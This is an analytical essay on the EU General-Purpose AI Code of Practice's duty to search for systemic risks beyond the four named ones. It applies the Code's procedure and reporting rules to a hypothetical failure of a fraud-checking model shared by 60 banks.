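The objection to this duty is mainly about predictability. A provider can prepare for four named risks by hiring specialists, building tests and setting limits before it trains a model. But a duty to find every other systemic risk has no clear stopping point, so after an accident a regulator can always say the provider should have searched longer. One of the chairs' drafting principles was that providers should have "a clear understanding of how to meet Measures". According to the chairs' notes in the European Commission's third draft, stakeholders had asked for more clarity about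 the scope and process of identifying risks, and the chairs tried to give guidance while keeping the process "practical and feasible".

Each extra risk also adds considerable work. Under the final Code, a signatory must fully assess every risk it identifies, from scenarios and tests to monitoring after release. Appendix 1.1 contains about a dozen examples. A company that identified all of them as systemic would have to assess 16 risks instead of four, and it could reuse few of its tests. A team that knows how to measure how much a model helps with nerve agents is no better placed than anyone else to measure harm to animals or to a country's economic security.

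Sixteen assessments could also be worse than four. With the same number of qualified staff, each assessment gets a quarter of the attention, and the company may resort to boilerplate. A short list makes companies easier to compare, too. When ten providers all report on cyber offence, the AI Office can see whose tests are weak, which it can't do if each provider reports on different harms.

Supporters of a short list can accept that it may become outdated, because the Code can be revised. Hugging Face wanted three of the four risks made optional, but it welcomed the third draft's appendix on regular updates. These updates would let companies "focus on risks that present more immediate concerns" instead of guessing what the technology might look like in several years. On this view, if shared models became a danger to banks, that danger should be added to the Code for all providers, rather than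 left for each provider to identify separately.

Finally, the Code is voluntary, so a company that finds it too open-ended can decline to sign. The civil society groups suspected that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up", and meant this as a criticism. But sign-up is also a sensible concern, since a demanding Code that few companies sign would give the AI Office fewer commitments to hold companies to.

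Updating the list is a limited way to cover new risks, because somebody has to notice a risk before anyone can add it, and the provider often sees the evidence first. Signatories also have to sign each update, so a company could decline an update and keep to the old list.

Whether compliance is too expensive depends on the company. Marcus noted that the drafters expected the rules to affect only 5 to 15 companies at any time, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what those companies spend on training compute. The final Code also lets a signatory reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. These points weaken the complaint about cost more than the complaint about predictability, because a rich company can be just as unsure whether it has searched enough.

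The final Code gives each side part of what it wanted. The critics got a compulsory search for risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, while providers got a fixed list of four risks and can decide for themselves whether any others they find are systemic.

### The final procedure, applied to the bank failure

Suppose the 60 banks together handle 40 million payments a day, and a fraud-checking model fails badly on one day in 1,000. If each bank used a different model and the models failed independently, the banks would have about 22 bad days a year in total. Those days would be scattered, and most customers would hardly notice.

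If all 60 banks use the same model, the average is still about 22 bad days per year, counted bank by bank. The danger comes from all the banks failing on the same day, which happens once every 1,000 days on average. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of payments that day, 2 million payments don't arrive.

Measure 2.1 of the final Code, by Samwald and colleagues, sets out how a provider must look for risks beyond the named ones. The provider starts with a list of candidate risks. A payments failure, for example, could fall under economic security or critical sectors, which are both examples in Appendix 1.1. The provider also has to consider background research and any incidents or near misses with similar models. If another company's model had briefly blocked payments at three banks the year before, the provider would find it hard to justify leaving the risk out.

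The Code still lets the provider vary the breadth and depth of its research. It lists methods such as market analysis, incident databases and expert interviews, but doesn't require any one of them. This discretion matters because the provider may not know that it has 60 banks as indirect customers. If the banks bought their fraud software from five suppliers, the provider sees only five business accounts. A market analysis might reveal that the banks all depend on the same model, but a review of the model's training data would not.

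Next, the provider analyses the nature and sources of the candidate risk. Several of the Code's listed sources apply, including the number of business users and a lack of reliable performance. Most of the contributing characteristics indicate a systemic risk: the failure grows with the model's reach, happens within hours, can spread from banks to shops and employers, and may start with a single faulty update. The effect on the market is significant, and the fault can pass through the suppliers' software to all the banks.

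The Code doesn't settle the remaining question of whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider can argue that it isn't, because unreliability isn't a capability and older models fail too. An about equally good argument is that it is, because banks depend on this model for being so capable and would not have let an older one reject payments without a human check.

Two of the Code's recitals give some support to including the risk. The rule on interpreting the appendix in good faith gives weight to the severity of harm, and under the precautionary principle signatories should project current adoption rates forward. If the number of banks has doubled every year, the provider should consider 120 banks as well as 60. But recitals only guide interpretation, and the provider decides whether to include the risk.

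The full assessment starts only if the provider accepts the risk as systemic at this point. The provider has to develop appropriate scenarios, such as a faulty update on the day when most employers pay salaries. It then has to test the model, for instance by running each new version on the same million past payments and counting how many decisions change.

The provider also has to estimate the risk, in words or numbers. If the chance of failure on any day is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 31%. If each blocked payment costs someone €15 in fees and lost time, a day of failure costs €30 million. These figures would fit one of the formats the Code suggests, a table that sets a range of probabilities against a range of damage in euros.

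The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code normally uses tiers based on what the model can do. These suit a model that gets steadily better at hacking, but they don't work well here, because a more skilled model may fail less often and still do more damage. For risks outside the mandatory four, a signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, the provider could decide that no untested version may check more than a tenth of its customers' payments at once. It must also add a safety margin and judge whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, both individually and together.

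If the risks aren't acceptable, the provider can't go ahead until it has reduced them. It could release updates to a few banks at a time and keep the previous version running as a backup. Both measures are a small burden compared with a day of missing salaries. A provider that rejected the risk two steps earlier might take the same measures as ordinary caution, but the Code wouldn't require them for this risk.

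### What the AI Office receives

The provider's decision about the bank failure also determines how much the AI Office learns about it. The main document the office receives is the Model Report, which a signatory submits by the time it puts a model on the market. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it. A signatory acting in good faith can submit the report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version.

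| Record | If the provider identifies the bank failure as systemic | If it rejects the bank failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | The risk modelling and estimate, all relevant test results, at least five random samples from each test, the mitigations, and the reasons why the risk is acceptable | A description of how it searched for risks, and its assumptions about how people will use the model |
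| Records available on request | Key decisions in the assessment, and detailed descriptions of the tests and safety measures | The decision to reject the risk, if it counts as a key decision |
| Later updates | New results if, for example, many more banks adopt the model | Nothing on this risk, unless a new search identifies it |

It isn't clear whether the Model Report must name the risks that a provider considered and rejected. Signatories must describe the results of their search and "any information relevant to understanding them". A list of rejected risks would help readers understand the results, but the Code expressly requires only a description of the process, and a company could describe its process accurately without naming the rejected risks.

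The records available on request fill part of this gap. Signatories have to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, but they don't have to compile these records until the office asks for them. The Code requires companies to keep documentation for at least ten years, but this rule comes after a list of technical documents and before the duty to track decisions, so a company could reasonably read it as covering only the technical documents. In that case, the reasons for rejecting a risk might be hard to recover a few years later, when the payments fail and somebody asks why nobody tested for it.

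The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The published frameworks of Anthropic and another provider are built around risks that match or closely resemble the mandatory four. Readers can't tell from this whether either company considered and rejected another risk, such as a bank failure, because the Code doesn't require a public record of rejected risks.

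Only the AI Office can check this systematically, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had enforcement powers to support the office's requests. The office would learn the most by asking each signatory for its list of candidate risks and its reason for rejecting each one it left out. If a provider had rejected the bank failure because older models can fail too, the office would learn how narrowly that provider reads Article 3(65). If the provider had never considered banks, the problem would be in how it searched for risks.

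The office can also influence signatories' next search for risks without changing the Code. When signatories compile their lists, they must take into account any relevant information that the office sends them or publishes. If it published a short notice about banks' dependence on the same few models, every signatory would have to consider the problem before its next release, although each could still conclude that the risk wasn't systemic.
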